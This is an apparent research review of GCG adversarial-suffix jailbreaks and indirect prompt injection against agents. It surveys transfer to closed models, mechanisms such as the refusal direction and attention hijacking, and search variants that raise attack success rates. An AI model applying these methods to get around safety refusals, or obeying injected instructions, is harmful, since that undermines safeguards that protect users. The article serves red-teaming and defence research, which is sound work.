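The same paper describes another apparent case of patching. A well-known handwritten jailbreak worked on 90% of requests to Vicuna but none to either OpenAI model. The researchers suspected that OpenAI had patched it because it was so popular.

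Some evidence suggests that GPT-3.5 remained vulnerable to other suffixes. According to *Stronger Universal and Transfer Attacks by Suppressing Refusals*, also from 2024, the best of 50 plain GCG suffixes from Llama 2 worked on 50% of requests to GPT-3.5-Turbo. If that test came after the patch, OpenAI had probably blocked individual strings without fixing the underlying weakness, but if it came before, the result doesn't help explain the fall.

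### Nine versions compared

*AttnGCG* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2024) has the most detailed results by model version. The researchers were testing a variant of GCG and ran plain GCG for comparison. They optimised suffixes on Llama-2-7B-Chat and on Mixtral-8x7B, an open model from Mistral, then tried them on closed models using 100 AdvBench requests. The table gives the success rates of plain GCG in per cent, as judged by GPT-4.

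| Target version | Suffixes from Llama 2 | Suffixes from Mixtral |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo-0613 | 40 | 11 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo-1106 | 74 | 45 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo-0125 | 82 | 43 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct | 99 | 94 |
| GPT-4-1106-Preview | 3 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini-Pro | 15 | 5 |
| Gemini-1.5-Flash | 0 | 1 |
| Gemini-1.5-Pro-latest | 0 | 0 |

Newer versions weren't always safer. Suffixes from Llama 2 worked about twice as often on the two later chat versions of GPT-3.5 as on the version from June 2023. The label "GPT-3.5" is therefore too vague for a replication, because two teams could both test "GPT-3.5" and get success rates of 40% and 82%.

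The near-perfect rates on GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct are probably weak evidence of transfer. OpenAI built that model to follow single instructions rather than hold a conversation, and it may have refused few requests to begin with. The table has no rates without a suffix, so the suffixes' contribution is unknown.

Wang and colleagues summarise these experiments as transfer to "closed-weight LLMs such as GPT-4", with an average success rate of 42.7% for plain GCG. This average is a poor guide to GPT-4 because eight of the 12 combinations of source and target involve GPT-3.5. Those eight average 61%, while the other four, on GPT-4-1106-Preview and Gemini-Pro, average 6%. The overall average also leaves out the three newest models.

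These results also help narrow down why GPT-4 looks much more robust than it did in 2023, when one suffix from Vicuna worked on 34.5% of requests. The stricter judges in later studies can't be the main reason, because the Llama 2 suffixes worked on only 9% of requests to GPT-4-1106-Preview even by a refusal-phrase check similar to the original one. Both sets of requests came from AdvBench. Vicuna may have been a better source of suffixes for GPT-4 than Llama 2 or Mixtral, but the Vicuna suffixes in *JailbreakBench* did no better. The most likely explanation is that OpenAI's later versions of GPT-4, or the filters around them, were more resistant. Luck in the original search may also have contributed.

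Wang and colleagues found that suffixes from Llama 2 had a 15% success rate on Gemini-1.5-Pro-latest before Google updated its API on 14 May 2024. When they tested it again on 18 May, the rate was zero. Their paper was not yet out, so Google is unlikely to have blocked their specific strings. A general change to the model or its filters seems more plausible. The word "latest" in the name means that Google can replace the model behind it, so anyone using the same name a week apart might be testing two different systems.

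### Exceptions on GPT-4 and GPT-4o

Some suffixes from open models work on commercial models, even though plain GCG's success rate is low. *Stronger Universal and Transfer Attacks by Suppressing Refusals* changed GCG's objective so that the search also favors suffixes that disable refusals inside the source model. The resulting suffixes worked on 86% of requests to GPT-3.5-Turbo, 36% to GPT-4 and 22% to GPT-4o. The attack required neither changes to the system prompt nor access to output token probabilities.

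The 22% rate on GPT-4o is more than ten times what Wang and colleagues found with plain GCG. Different requests, judges and ways of choosing suffixes could explain part of the gap. Still, the result is a good reason not to treat 1% or 2% as the upper limit for attacks on GPT-4o.

### 2026: suffixes against AI agents

The newest closed models in this record are from 2025, and they were tested on a different task. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) studied indirect prompt injection against agents, which are language models that can use tools such as email and calendars. In this attack, an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent will read while working for someone else.

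For example, a user asks who else is coming to a networking event. The agent opens the calendar entry, which contains an instruction to email a greeting to a stranger. The attack succeeds if the agent sends the email.

This differs from a jailbreak in several ways:

- In a jailbreak, the user is normally the attacker. In an indirect injection, the user is the victim, and the attacker controls only part of the material the agent reads.
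- A jailbreak has to overcome a refusal. Sending a greeting is harmless in itself, so the injection instead has to make the agent treat text in a calendar entry as a command.
- A jailbreak needs a harmful reply. An injection needs the agent to call the right tool with the right details, such as the correct address and subject line.

Success is easier to measure for a prompt injection than for a jailbreak, because software can check whether the agent took the requested action, such as sending an email. But the success rates for the two aren't comparable. Injection could be easier because the model has no dangerous request to refuse, or harder because the agent has to carry out the action as well as agree to it.

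Hofer and colleagues put 15 adversarial tokens before the hidden instruction and 15 after it. They optimised these on the small open model Qwen3-4B for 800 steps with 256 candidates per step, about four fifths of the original GCG's total budget. The target response was a sentence agreeing to carry out the instruction. In some searches they tailored the tokens to a single task, and in others they looked for universal tokens that would work across many.

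They then tried the results on seven other models, without further optimisation. These are the success rates in per cent:

| Model | Tokens for a single task | Universal tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (source) | 61.3 | 47.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7 | 36.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4 | 29.6 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 21.7 | 22.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9 | 7.7 |
| GPT-5 | below 2 | below 2 |
| GPT-5-mini | below 2 | below 2 |
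| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | below 2 | below 2 |

Transfer within the Qwen family fell only slightly with size. Qwen3-235B has nearly 60 times as many parameters as the source model, yet the universal tokens kept more than 60% of their effectiveness on it. They kept little of it on the closed models from other companies. Hofer and colleagues conclude that differences in architecture and training are a bigger barrier than size alone. The comparison supports this for Qwen, but all the models from other families were closed, so it can't separate the effects of changing family from those of a company's hidden safeguards.

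### What the 2026 rates leave out

Hofer and colleagues tested transfer only for attacks that had already worked on the source model, Qwen3-4B. They chose 20 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's goal for which the search had found tokens that worked at least some of the time. This is a sensible way to study transfer, since a failed attack has nothing to transfer, but the resulting rates overstate how often an attacker would succeed from scratch.

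On the full set of 80 combinations, single-task tokens worked on Qwen3-4B only 23.0% of the time, compared with 61.3% on the selected ones. If attacks that failed on the source also failed everywhere else, the rate on Qwen3-32B would fall in proportion:

24.7% × 23.0 / 61.3 ≈ 9%

The within-family rates may also include attacks that would have worked without adversarial tokens. On Qwen3-4B, the hidden instruction alone worked about 25% of the time in a messaging environment and 20% in a banking one, though almost never in the other two. The transfer results include no such baseline for the larger Qwen models, so the adversarial tokens could account for considerably less than the 22% to 36%.

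The 7.7% success rate on Gemini is uncertain because it averages only four universal searches. A single unusually good result could account for all of it. If one suffix had worked 31% of the time and the other three had never worked, the average would be about the same.

Using only one source model probably made transfer harder. Hofer and colleagues point out that optimising on several models at once, as in the 2023 paper, might raise the rates. The search was also fairly weak in this setting. In a test on two of the four environments, choosing replacement tokens at random did about as well as using gradients.

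GPT-5 also resisted better attacks, though not completely. The researchers tried TAP, in which a language model writes an injection and repeatedly refines it using the target's replies. TAP succeeded in less than 5% of attempts on GPT-5. When it ran four searches for each combination, at least one attempt succeeded for about 14% of combinations. When it ran four searches for injections meant to work across many tasks, at least one succeeded for 30%. GPT-5 often asked the user a clarifying question instead of acting, which stops an injection even if the model hasn't recognised it as hostile.

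### Why closed models can't give a clean replication

A clean replication would run the original suffix on the original model with the original settings. For a closed model, nobody outside the company can guarantee more than the suffix. Companies retire old versions, after which the original experiment can't be repeated. Meade and colleagues note that even while a version is available, its developer may have patched it against known suffixes without telling anyone.

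Outsiders also don't know whether the company adds a system prompt, screens the user's message before the model receives it, or checks the reply before sending it. Such details can change a result substantially. In Beyer and colleagues' tests on an open model, removing the system message alone lowered GCG's score by 30 points. A refusal from a commercial service may come from a filter, in which case it doesn't show how the model itself would respond.

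Other researchers need the exact suffixes to check a result, but if the suffixes are published, companies can use them to block the attack, which would compromise later tests. A researcher could publish half of the suffixes and hold back the rest for a later test. If only the published half stopped working, the company probably blocked those specific strings.

Recording dates is easier, and the *JailbreakBench* leaderboard automatically stores the evaluation date with each submission. A later test should also include the requests without suffixes and a few new suffixes. Otherwise, a lower success rate could mean either that the service now refuses more requests in general or only that the old suffixes no longer work.

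Under these conditions, a successful attack is stronger evidence than a failed one. A harmful reply from GPT-3.5 in early 2024 is evidence that the service was vulnerable then, even if OpenAI changed it later. Several teams got such replies with suffixes optimized on Vicuna, Llama 2 and Mixtral, using different judges, so the finding that GCG suffixes could transfer to GPT-3.5 is secure.

Plain GCG suffixes rarely worked on the November 2023 and January 2024 versions of GPT-4 as OpenAI served them to researchers. The higher rate from the summer of 2023 was for an earlier version, so these results don't refute it. For GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the evidence is one study of prompt injection with one small source model, Qwen3-4B. It makes easy transfer from Qwen3-4B to those agents unlikely, but it doesn't show how often a suffix from a stronger or more similar source model would get either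 model to answer a request it normally refuses.

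## What explains when a suffix transfers?

The best-supported explanation is that a successful suffix draws the model's attention away from the request just before the reply begins, which suppresses an internal signal that leads to refusal. This explains fairly well why one suffix can work on many requests to the same model. Transfer between models is less well understood. It seems easier when the two models represent text in similar ways, but some models are hard to attack even with suffixes developed on closely related models.

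### Shared training data

Zou and colleagues proposed that their suffixes worked on GPT-3.5 because of distillation, since Vicuna had learned from ChatGPT's replies. If so, suffixes from a model trained to imitate Claude should work better on Claude, and suffixes from models unrelated to ChatGPT should do badly on GPT-3.5.

Their paper partly tests this. They optimised suffixes on different source models and averaged the success rates over a group of black-box models. Suffixes optimised on LLaMA models fine-tuned on Claude's replies had the highest average. This suggests that the source model's training data matters, but the average doesn't show whether Claude itself became easier to attack. If these suffixes worked better on every target, a match between the fine-tuned models and Claude couldn't be the reason.

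Meade and colleagues ran a harder test, using a model fine-tuned on Llama-2-7B-Chat's replies. It had the same architecture, tokenizer and pretraining as the original, so conditions for transfer were about as good as they could be. GCG broke this copy easily, but the resulting suffixes, like those from the other source sets, hardly transferred to Llama-2-7B-Chat. Training a model to imitate the target is therefore not enough to make suffixes transfer.

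Distillation doesn't seem to be necessary for transfer either. Llama 2 is not a ChatGPT imitation, yet its suffixes did better on the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 in the tests by Wang and colleagues (74%) than Vicuna's did in *JailbreakBench* (47%). The two studies used different requests and judges, so the size of the gap means little, but if distillation explained transfer, Vicuna's suffixes should have done better.

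### The refusal direction

As a language model processes text, each of its layers calculates a long list of numbers for every token, called an activation. An activation can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for a direction in this space that separates requests a model refuses from requests it answers. They ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through each model, averaged the activations in each group and took the difference:

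r = mean activation (harmful) − mean activation (harmless)

They calculated r at every layer for each template token between the request and the reply. They then kept the vector that best controlled refusals on a separate set of instructions.

To test whether this direction causes refusals, they removed it from every activation x, using

x′ = x − (r̂ · x) r̂

where r̂ is r scaled to length 1. They did this on 13 open models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, and the models stopped refusing many harmful requests. When the researchers added r to the activations instead, the models refused harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

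These are interventions, so they are good evidence that the direction helps cause refusals, but it doesn't fully control them in every setting. With Llama 2's default system message, removing the direction gave a success rate on HarmBench of 22.6% for the 7B model and 4.4% for the 70B model. Without the message, the rates were 79.9% and 62.9%.

Treating refusal as a single direction is also a simplification. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) calculated a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal and found that the directions differed, although the safety-related ones were similar. *Minionese* (2026) describes later work that found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal, so a jailbreak may suppress the refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful.

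Arditi and colleagues also tested an adversarial suffix on Qwen 1.8B, using 128 harmful requests that the model normally refused. Adding random tokens to the requests left the model's activations strongly aligned with the refusal direction, but adding the suffix reduced the alignment to about the level of harmless requests. The researchers caution that they tested only one suffix on one model.

### Three measurements on 40,000 suffixes

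Ball, Hasrati and colleagues tested the idea on a much larger scale in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025; published in a journal in June 2026). For each of four models, they ran GCG 100 times on each of 100 requests. They then tried every suffix on the other 99 requests to the same model, for a total of 990,000 trials per model. In a sample check, a human reviewer agreed with the automated judge on 98.65% of replies.

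Let v be the refusal direction, a the activation for the request alone, and b the activation for the request with the suffix. The study relates success to three quantities:

- **Refusal connectivity**, a · v, is how strongly the request activates the refusal direction by itself.
- **Suffix push**, a · v − b · v, is how far the suffix moves the activation away from refusal.
- **Orthogonal shift** is how far the suffix moves the activation sideways, at right angles to v.

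Suppose each activation had only two numbers and v were (1, 0). If a request had the activation (5, 2) and adding a suffix changed it to (1, 5), the connectivity would be 5, the push 4 and the sideways shift 3.

Ball and colleagues fitted a logistic regression with all three quantities, accounting for differences in how easy the requests were and how strong the suffixes were. The table shows how much the log-odds of success change when each quantity rises by one standard deviation. The last column is for suffixes from Llama 3.2 tried on Qwen.

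| Quantity | Qwen2.5-3B | Vicuna-13B | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama 3.2 to Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal connectivity | −1.29 | −4.85 | −1.38 | −0.18 (not significant) | −1.26 |
| Suffix push | 3.05 | 3.45 | 3.61 | 1.06 | 1.34 |
| Orthogonal shift | 0.29 | −0.78 | −0.28 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Variation explained | 69% | 50% | 59% | 19% | 35% |

On Qwen, the fitted chance of success is about 3% for a typical request and suffix with average values of all three quantities. Increasing the push by one standard deviation raises it to 39%. On Llama 3.2, the same change raises it only from 0.14% to 0.41%. The sideways shift matters less, and its effect changes sign between models.

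The negative effect of connectivity comes partly from how the quantities are defined. Push is measured from the request's starting point, so of two requests that receive the same push, the one that started closer to refusal also ends closer to it. When Ball and colleagues analysed connectivity by itself, it had a significant effect only on Vicuna. Some of that effect may come from requests that Vicuna answers without any suffix, because the 990,000 trials include them.

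The large effect of push also needs careful interpretation, because push is measured in the same trial whose outcome it predicts, just before the model replies, and so comes close to measuring the refusal itself. It helps explain how a successful suffix works, but not why a suffix found with one request also produces a large push on another.

Ball and colleagues found that similarity in meaning between two requests explains little of whether a suffix transfers from one to the other. They measured similarity in two ways, one using the model's own activations and the other using a separate text-embedding model. Greater similarity went with more transfer on all four models, but it explained at most 4.8% of the variation, and almost none on Vicuna. With 990,000 trials, even a tiny effect is statistically significant.

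The evidence on transfer between models is much thinner. It covers one pair, Llama 3.2 and Qwen, with 9,900 trials in each direction. Suffixes transferred better from Llama 3.2 to Qwen than from Qwen to Llama 3.2. Push again predicted success in the first direction, but no quantity had a significant effect in the second, probably because there were so few successes.

Regressions can't show that push causes transfer, so Ball and colleagues also tried two interventions. In the first, Vicuna reworded each request ten times. Rewordings that activated the refusal direction more strongly tended to be harder to attack, but the correlations were only −0.08 on Qwen and −0.18 on Llama 3.2. Vicuna's instructions allowed phrases such as "hypothetically speaking", which may affect refusals in other ways.

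The second intervention used 20 requests to Llama 3.2 and changed GCG's loss to reward either push or sideways shift. Rewarding push raised the success rate from 1.38% to 2.14% at the best of six settings, but the two strongest settings lowered it to about 1%. In a smaller test, rewarding sideways shift raised the rate from 1.45% to 2.65% at best. This is better causal evidence than the regressions, but the gains are only about one percentage point, and the researchers chose the best setting using the same requests on which they measured the gains.

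### Attention

A suffix suppresses the refusal direction most likely through attention, the part of a language model that lets the calculation at one token use information from earlier tokens. Attention is divided into many parallel units called heads. Arditi and colleagues examined the eight heads that contributed most to the refusal direction in Qwen 1.8B. These heads normally attended mainly to the request, but with the adversarial suffix added they attended to the suffix instead.

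Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, studied this effect with 1,200 GCG suffixes on Gemma2-2B. They optimised each suffix on a single request, then measured its universality as its success rate on 741 requests. Most suffixes worked on more than 2% of requests, and the strongest on 20% to 60%.

They first looked for the route through which a suffix affects the reply. In 1,000 successful attacks, they blocked attention from the final template tokens (those between the user's text and the reply) to the suffix. Nearly all the attacks then failed. Blocking other routes, such as the one from the suffix to the opening words of the reply, had far less effect.

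The suffix must do more than make the model begin its reply with "Sure". When Ben-Tov and colleagues wrote that opening into the reply themselves and blocked the same route again, more than 60% of the attacks still failed for most suffixes.

They also ran the test in reverse on 300 pairs of attacks, each pair containing one failed and one successful attack with the same request. When they copied the attention outputs at the template tokens from the successful attack into the failed one, the failed attack succeeded in most cases. Together, the two tests are strong evidence that this route is necessary for GCG's effect on Gemma2 and usually sufficient for it.

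To measure how far a suffix takes over these tokens, the researchers used a dominance score. If y is the total attention output at the last token before the reply, and c is the part that comes from the suffix, the score is

D = (c · y) / ‖y‖²

The scores of all the tokens in the prompt add up to 1, so a score of 0.9 means the suffix supplies nearly all of the output. GCG suffixes scored about 1.5 times as high as other kinds of added text, including handwritten jailbreaks. The request's contribution fell to almost zero. The reply can still be on topic because the tokens the model generates afterwards can attend to the request directly.

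More universal suffixes tended to have higher dominance scores. Across 350 suffixes, the rank correlation between universality and dominance was 0.55 (95% confidence interval 0.47 to 0.62) at the layer where the link was strongest. The pattern held even among attacks that the model refused, so high dominance isn't just a by-product of success. The correlation also fits the finding that similarity of meaning predicts little, since a suffix that outweighs the request should work whatever the request is about. But it leaves much of the variation in universality unexplained.

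Ben-Tov and colleagues then weakened the effect. For any prompt, they found the strongest 1% of attention contributions from the user's text to the template tokens and reduced them to a tenth of their size. They tested this on 1,500 GCG prompts per model, chosen so that about 60% worked beforehand:

| Model | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 60.0% | 9.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60.0% | 16.3% |
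| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.0% | 23.7% |

The change lowered the models' scores by at most 1.0 point on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, and 2.2 points on AlpacaEval, which rates answers to ordinary instructions. The test used existing suffixes, so it doesn't show how well the defence would work against suffixes optimised for the altered model. The researchers also strengthened the effect by rewarding it during the search, which produced more universal suffixes.

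These findings concern transfer between requests. A suffix that takes over attention in one model might also do so in another model with similar attention heads, but the study didn't test its suffixes on other models.

### Overfitting to the source model

A long search may adapt a suffix to quirks of the source model that other models lack. When Zou and colleagues optimized a suffix on two Vicuna and two Guanaco models, its success rate on black-box models rose during the first half of the run as the loss fell. In the second half, the loss levelled off and the success rate began to fall. They read this as a sign of overfitting and noted that stopping earlier sometimes improved transfer.

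This observation comes from one run, so the later decline could be specific to that search. If the pattern is general, the usual practice of keeping the suffix with the lowest loss may not select the one that transfers best. Meade and colleagues chose their suffixes this way after searches of up to 24 hours, which may have reduced transfer in their main experiments. Long searches can't fully explain their Llama 2 results, because the suffixes also failed on Llama-2-7B in their 500-step repeat of the original test.

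### Shared representations

Two models may share weaknesses because they represent text in similar ways, whether or not one learned from the other. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025; later retitled *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*) compared 20 open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. To measure similarity, it found the 100 nearest neighbours of each of 10,000 harmless prompts in each model's activations. The score is the number of neighbour pairs that two models share, divided by the number that appear in either. If two models agreed on 50 of the 100 neighbours for every prompt, the score would be 50/150, or 0.33.

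They then applied 33 jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests and ran the resulting 10,329 prompts on every model. For each pair of models, they calculated how well a prompt's average score on one model predicted whether it would work on the other. The predictions were always good for pairs with very similar representations, but only sometimes for less similar pairs. The link between similarity and prediction was stronger among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

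This part of the study is correlational, and it used a fixed collection of jailbreaks instead of GCG suffixes. Models from one family also share much of their training, which could produce both the similar representations and the shared weaknesses.

Angell and colleagues therefore made models more alike and measured the effect. In three pairs of models from different families, they fine-tuned the source model on the target's replies to 52,000 harmless instructions, mixed with the source's own refusals of harmful ones. The largest change came from training Qwen2.5-14B on replies from Gemma-2-27B, which raised the similarity score from 0.28 to 0.42. This is equivalent to the two models agreeing on about 59 neighbours out of 100 instead of 44.

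After this training, jailbreaks that were strong on the source model worked better on the target in all three pairs, and so did new suffixes that the researchers optimised with GCG. This is close to the test Zou and colleagues had proposed, although with open models as the targets. The result supports a modest version of the distillation explanation, in which imitation helps suffixes transfer but doesn't guarantee it. The source never saw how the target responded to harmful requests, so it can't simply have copied the target's refusals.

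However, the training may have helped by making the source model harder to attack. The comparison counts only jailbreaks that are strong on the source, and those that still worked after it was trained on thousands of refusals might be stronger against any model. Training the source on replies from an unrelated model, then testing on the original target, would help separate the two explanations.

Other evidence, including Wertheizer and colleagues' results for Starling and OpenChat, links transfer to shared representations. *One Leak Away* (2025) trained classifiers on the activations of Llama-2-7B-Chat to predict which jailbreaks would work on models fine-tuned from it. From about the 15th layer onwards, the classifiers were right at least 75% of the time on a fine-tuned model not used in training. This is a correlation among closely related models, so it is weak evidence about transfer to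 a model from another company.

Angell and colleagues measured how well a jailbreak's strength on one model predicts whether it works on another. These predictions can be accurate even when very few jailbreaks transfer. If only 1% of jailbreaks succeeded on the target, and those were the strongest 1% on the source, the prediction would be perfect. So their finding isn't necessarily contradicted by that of Meade and colleagues, who tested two Llama 2 chat models and found that suffixes didn't transfer between them, even though they belong to the same family. Similar representations may therefore help to explain which suffixes transfer, while the overall rate depends more on how robust the target is.

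## Do later variants improve on GCG?

Some later variants improve on GCG by a wide margin. The largest gains have come from changing what the search aims for, because GCG's usual target response is a poor fit for newer models. Changes to the search procedure have mostly brought smaller gains. When one team gave 33 methods the same computing budget, most did worse than plain GCG.

### Changing what the search aims for

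*AdvPrefix* (Zhu, Amos and colleagues, 2024) argues that a fixed opening such as "Sure, here is" is a poor target. A model can open that way and still not answer, and some models rarely open that way, which makes the target needlessly hard to reach. Llama 3, for example, usually begins with "Here". Dropping "Sure" from the target gave GCG lower losses and higher success rates on that model.

The researchers ran 800 GCG attacks on four models and labelled the replies by hand. About 90% of the attacks failed on each model, but the kind of failure varied. Llama 2 mostly refused outright, while Gemma 2 seldom refused and tended instead to agree, then stop partway or stray from the request. In one reply quoted in the paper, a model took the verb "plant" literally and gave gardening advice.

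Zhu and colleagues therefore choose a separate opening for each model and request. They favour openings that the model is already fairly likely to produce and that usually lead to a complete, relevant answer when written into the reply. These aims often conflict. For the teapot model, "Here is a description of a teapot, starting with the spout" would be harder to elicit than "Here is" but would leave less room for evasion.

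The table gives GCG's success rates in per cent with suffixes of 20 and 40 tokens.

| Model | Usual target, 20 tokens | Usual target, 40 tokens | Chosen target, 20 tokens | Chosen target, 40 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 13.0 | 26.1 | 24.0 | 38.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 12.8 | 16.4 | 54.6 | 69.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.8 | 16.5 | 45.0 | 53.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 11.2 | 9.5 | 42.0 | 51.0 |

On the three newer models, doubling the suffix length helped more with the chosen targets, adding about 9 to 15 points, than with the usual target, where it added at most four. The paper's abstract reports a bigger gain on Llama 3, from 14% to 80%, but that comes from an experiment in which GCG optimized the whole prompt instead of a suffix.

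The judge that scored the replies had also helped pick the openings, which favours the new method. The relative gains were similar under three other judges, so most of the improvement is probably real.

Geisler and colleagues go further and drop the fixed opening as the goal. Their search maximises the expected harmfulness of whatever the model writes:

E[h(y)]

where y is a reply drawn from the model and h(y) is a judge's score between 0 and 1. At each step, the judge scores a few replies, including some that the model has just written. The search then looks for changes to the prompt that make the above-average replies more likely and the below-average ones less likely. This is REINFORCE, a standard method from reinforcement learning, applied to the prompt instead of the model's weights. If the teapot model happens to begin a description with "Teapots are", the search can build on that,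 even though the word "Sure" never appears.

With 200 HarmBench requests and GCG's other settings unchanged, the new objective raised the success rate from 35% to 73% on Llama 3 8B and from 32% to 56% on Llama 2 7B. Each step takes more computation, but in a smaller test on Llama 3 the new objective did better than ordinary GCG at most running times. The main weakness is that the same judge guided the search and scored the final replies. Geisler and colleagues reviewed a random sample of successful attacks and found no systematic errors.

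They also tried choosing swaps at random and using the new objective only to pick the best one. This beat ordinary GCG by a large margin, so the gradient seems to matter less than the objective used to score candidates.

*TAO-Attack* keeps the fixed opening but adds a penalty for refusals that come after it. In simplified form, the loss is

L = −log p(target) + α log p(refusal | target)

where the refusal is one that the model gave earlier and α sets the strength of the penalty. Once the model does produce the opening, the search penalises whatever the model currently writes next. This pushes the model away from the harmless answer it is giving.

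### When a lower loss stops helping

The hand-labelled replies in *AdvPrefix* show that as GCG's loss fell, outright refusals became rarer but incomplete and off-topic replies took their place. The failure rate stayed above 80%. Zhu and colleagues then wrote the whole target into the model's reply, which is equivalent to a loss of zero, but this did little better than the suffixes.

In *TACS* (August 2026), Xiao tracked the loss and the success rate through 500-step searches for a universal suffix on Llama 3 8B. GCG's loss kept falling to the end, but the success rate hardly changed after about step 350. Xiao calls this reward hacking, which means optimising a stand-in measure until it no longer tracks the real aim. The curves are for one model, so the success rate may level off at a different step on others.

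An attack can also succeed while the target is still unlikely. Geisler and colleagues traced one run on Llama 3 with their own objective. A randomly sampled reply was already harmful at step 7, and the model's greedy reply was harmful by step 17. After that, the loss on the usual target rose again while the sampled replies became more harmful.

The loss is still useful early in a search. A search that never makes the target likely has usually failed, as with the suffix for Qwen3-8B that worked on 1 of 100 requests. But if the target's probability rises from 0.6 to 0.95, the loss falls about tenfold, from 0.51 to 0.05, while under greedy decoding the model writes the same opening in both cases. Success then depends on how the model continues after that opening, which the loss doesn't measure.

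Xiao proposes choosing swaps by giving extra weight to the first words of the target and to signs that a swap leaves room for improvement at the next step. On Llama 3, this raised the success rate from 20.5% with plain GCG to 96.0%. Both methods tested 128 candidates per step, a quarter of the number used in the original GCG.

### Many short runs or one long one?

A search for a universal suffix normally selects the suffix with the lowest average loss over its requests, but a different suffix can work on more of them. Suppose suffix A has losses of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 4.5 on four requests, and suffix B has a loss of 1.3 on each. If the model complies whenever the loss is below 1.5, A works on three requests and B works on all four. The search still keeps A, because its average loss is 1.2 and B's is 1.3.

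In *Breadth Beats Depth* (September 2026), Xiao, Wei and colleagues address this by giving extra weight to the requests with the highest losses. They also replace the single 500-step run with ten runs of 30 steps, then continue the four most promising suffixes for 50 steps each, which keeps the total at 500. They make every choice using only the source model and the 20 requests in the search.

On Llama-2-7B-Chat, GCG's average success rate over three random seeds rose from 43.7% to 78.7%. On seven other models, including versions of Gemini and GPT-3.5, the average rose from 52.5% to 69.7%.

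The new way of choosing suffixes seems to have mattered more than breadth, the factor credited in the title. When the researchers made the short runs but picked the final suffix by average loss, the rate on Llama 2 was 55.0%. The new selection rule therefore accounts for about 24 of the 35 points gained.

Oddly, plain GCG varied by only 1.2 points between seeds in this study, compared with about 20 in Meade and colleagues' reproduction. If full-length runs did vary that little, running several would help less.

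The GCG baseline also differs between the two 2026 papers, even though they share a first author and describe nearly the same set-up, with the same source model, benchmark, judge, number of steps and number of candidates. Plain GCG scored 30.8% on Llama 2 in the August paper and 43.7% in the September one, while a rival method called GJO scored 64.0% and 64.3%. Something in the set-up evidently affected GCG far more than GJO, so the size of an improvement over GCG depends on which version of GCG the researchers ran.

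### Choosing swaps and checking them

Some variants leave the objective alone and try to find good swaps faster. MAC, from 2024, adds momentum, which means that it ranks tokens by a running average of the gradients:

m_new = μ m_old + (1 − μ) g

where g is the current gradient and μ sets how much weight the past gets. A token that looks promising for several steps in a row can then outrank one that looks good only once.

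Another variant, I-GCG, can change several tokens at once by merging swaps that ranked well separately. In the teapot example, GCG got stuck at "kettle please", where the loss is 2.8. Suppose the sample contains "please please", at 4.6, and "kettle spout", at 3.3. Each swap alone raises the loss, but together they give "please spout", at 0.7. Merging can also produce a bad combination, so the search has to compute the merged suffix's loss before accepting it.

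*TAO-Attack* deals with large steps in poor directions by first shortlisting the tokens whose embeddings lie closest to the direction in which the loss falls fastest. It then favours larger steps among those tokens. In the teapot example, this would correctly rank "kettle" ahead of "spout".

Probe Sampling aims to speed up the search with a small surrogate model. Checking candidates is the slowest part of GCG, so even a rough substitute for the full model could save a lot of computation.

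On AdvBench, *TAO-Attack* reports success rates for Llama-2-7B-Chat of 54% with GCG, 56% with MAC and 56% with Probe Sampling. All the newly measured rates in its table are even numbers, which suggests a test of 50 requests, so a two-point gain would be a single request. A small gain doesn't count against Probe Sampling if it reaches the same result with less computation. I-GCG and *TAO-Attack* both reached 100% on all three models in the table, so the test can't show which is better.

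I-GCG did much worse in the September 2026 study by Xiao and colleagues. Its universal suffixes for Llama 2 had a success rate of 29.8%, compared with 43.7% for plain GCG. *TAO-Attack* searched separately for each request and used a different test set, so the results don't contradict each other. But they show that a variant's lead in one set-up may not hold in another.

### Before or after the request

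GCG puts its tokens after the request, but the same search can optimise a prefix. *Beyond Suffixes* (Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan, 2026) compared the two positions on five models, with 100 AdvBench requests and GPT-4 as the judge. In the last column, an attack counts as successful if the tokens optimised as a suffix worked in either position.

| Model | Prefix (%) | Suffix (%) | Suffix tokens, either position (%) |
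|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | 10 | 11 | 12 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60 | 45 | 46 |
| Mistral-7B | 71 | 94 | 94 |
| Llama 2 7B | 35 | 40 | 41 |
| Vicuna-7B | 83 | 91 | 97 |

Neither position is consistently better. The suffix's lead on Mistral is far too large to be chance, and the prefix's lead on Qwen, at about two standard errors, is probably real. The other differences could easily be noise. It therefore makes sense to try both positions when testing a model.

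Eddoubi and colleagues also report that moving the tokens greatly improves transfer. Suffixes optimised on Llama 2 worked on 24% of requests to Vicuna when placed after the request, but on 73% when a success in either position counted. The gain may be due more to Vicuna than to the suffixes. Prefixes optimised on any of the other four models worked on Vicuna 48% to 54% of the time, so Vicuna may comply about half the time whenever gibberish comes first. Testing Vicuna with random prefixes would settle this.

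The prefix results also complicate the attention explanation for why suffixes work. When the model wrote the target response after a successful prefix attack, its attention at most layers remained mainly on the request. This suggests that prefixes may work differently from suffixes. It doesn't refute the finding that suffixes dominate the template tokens just before the reply, because the new study measured attention from different tokens.

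### Searching through continuous values again

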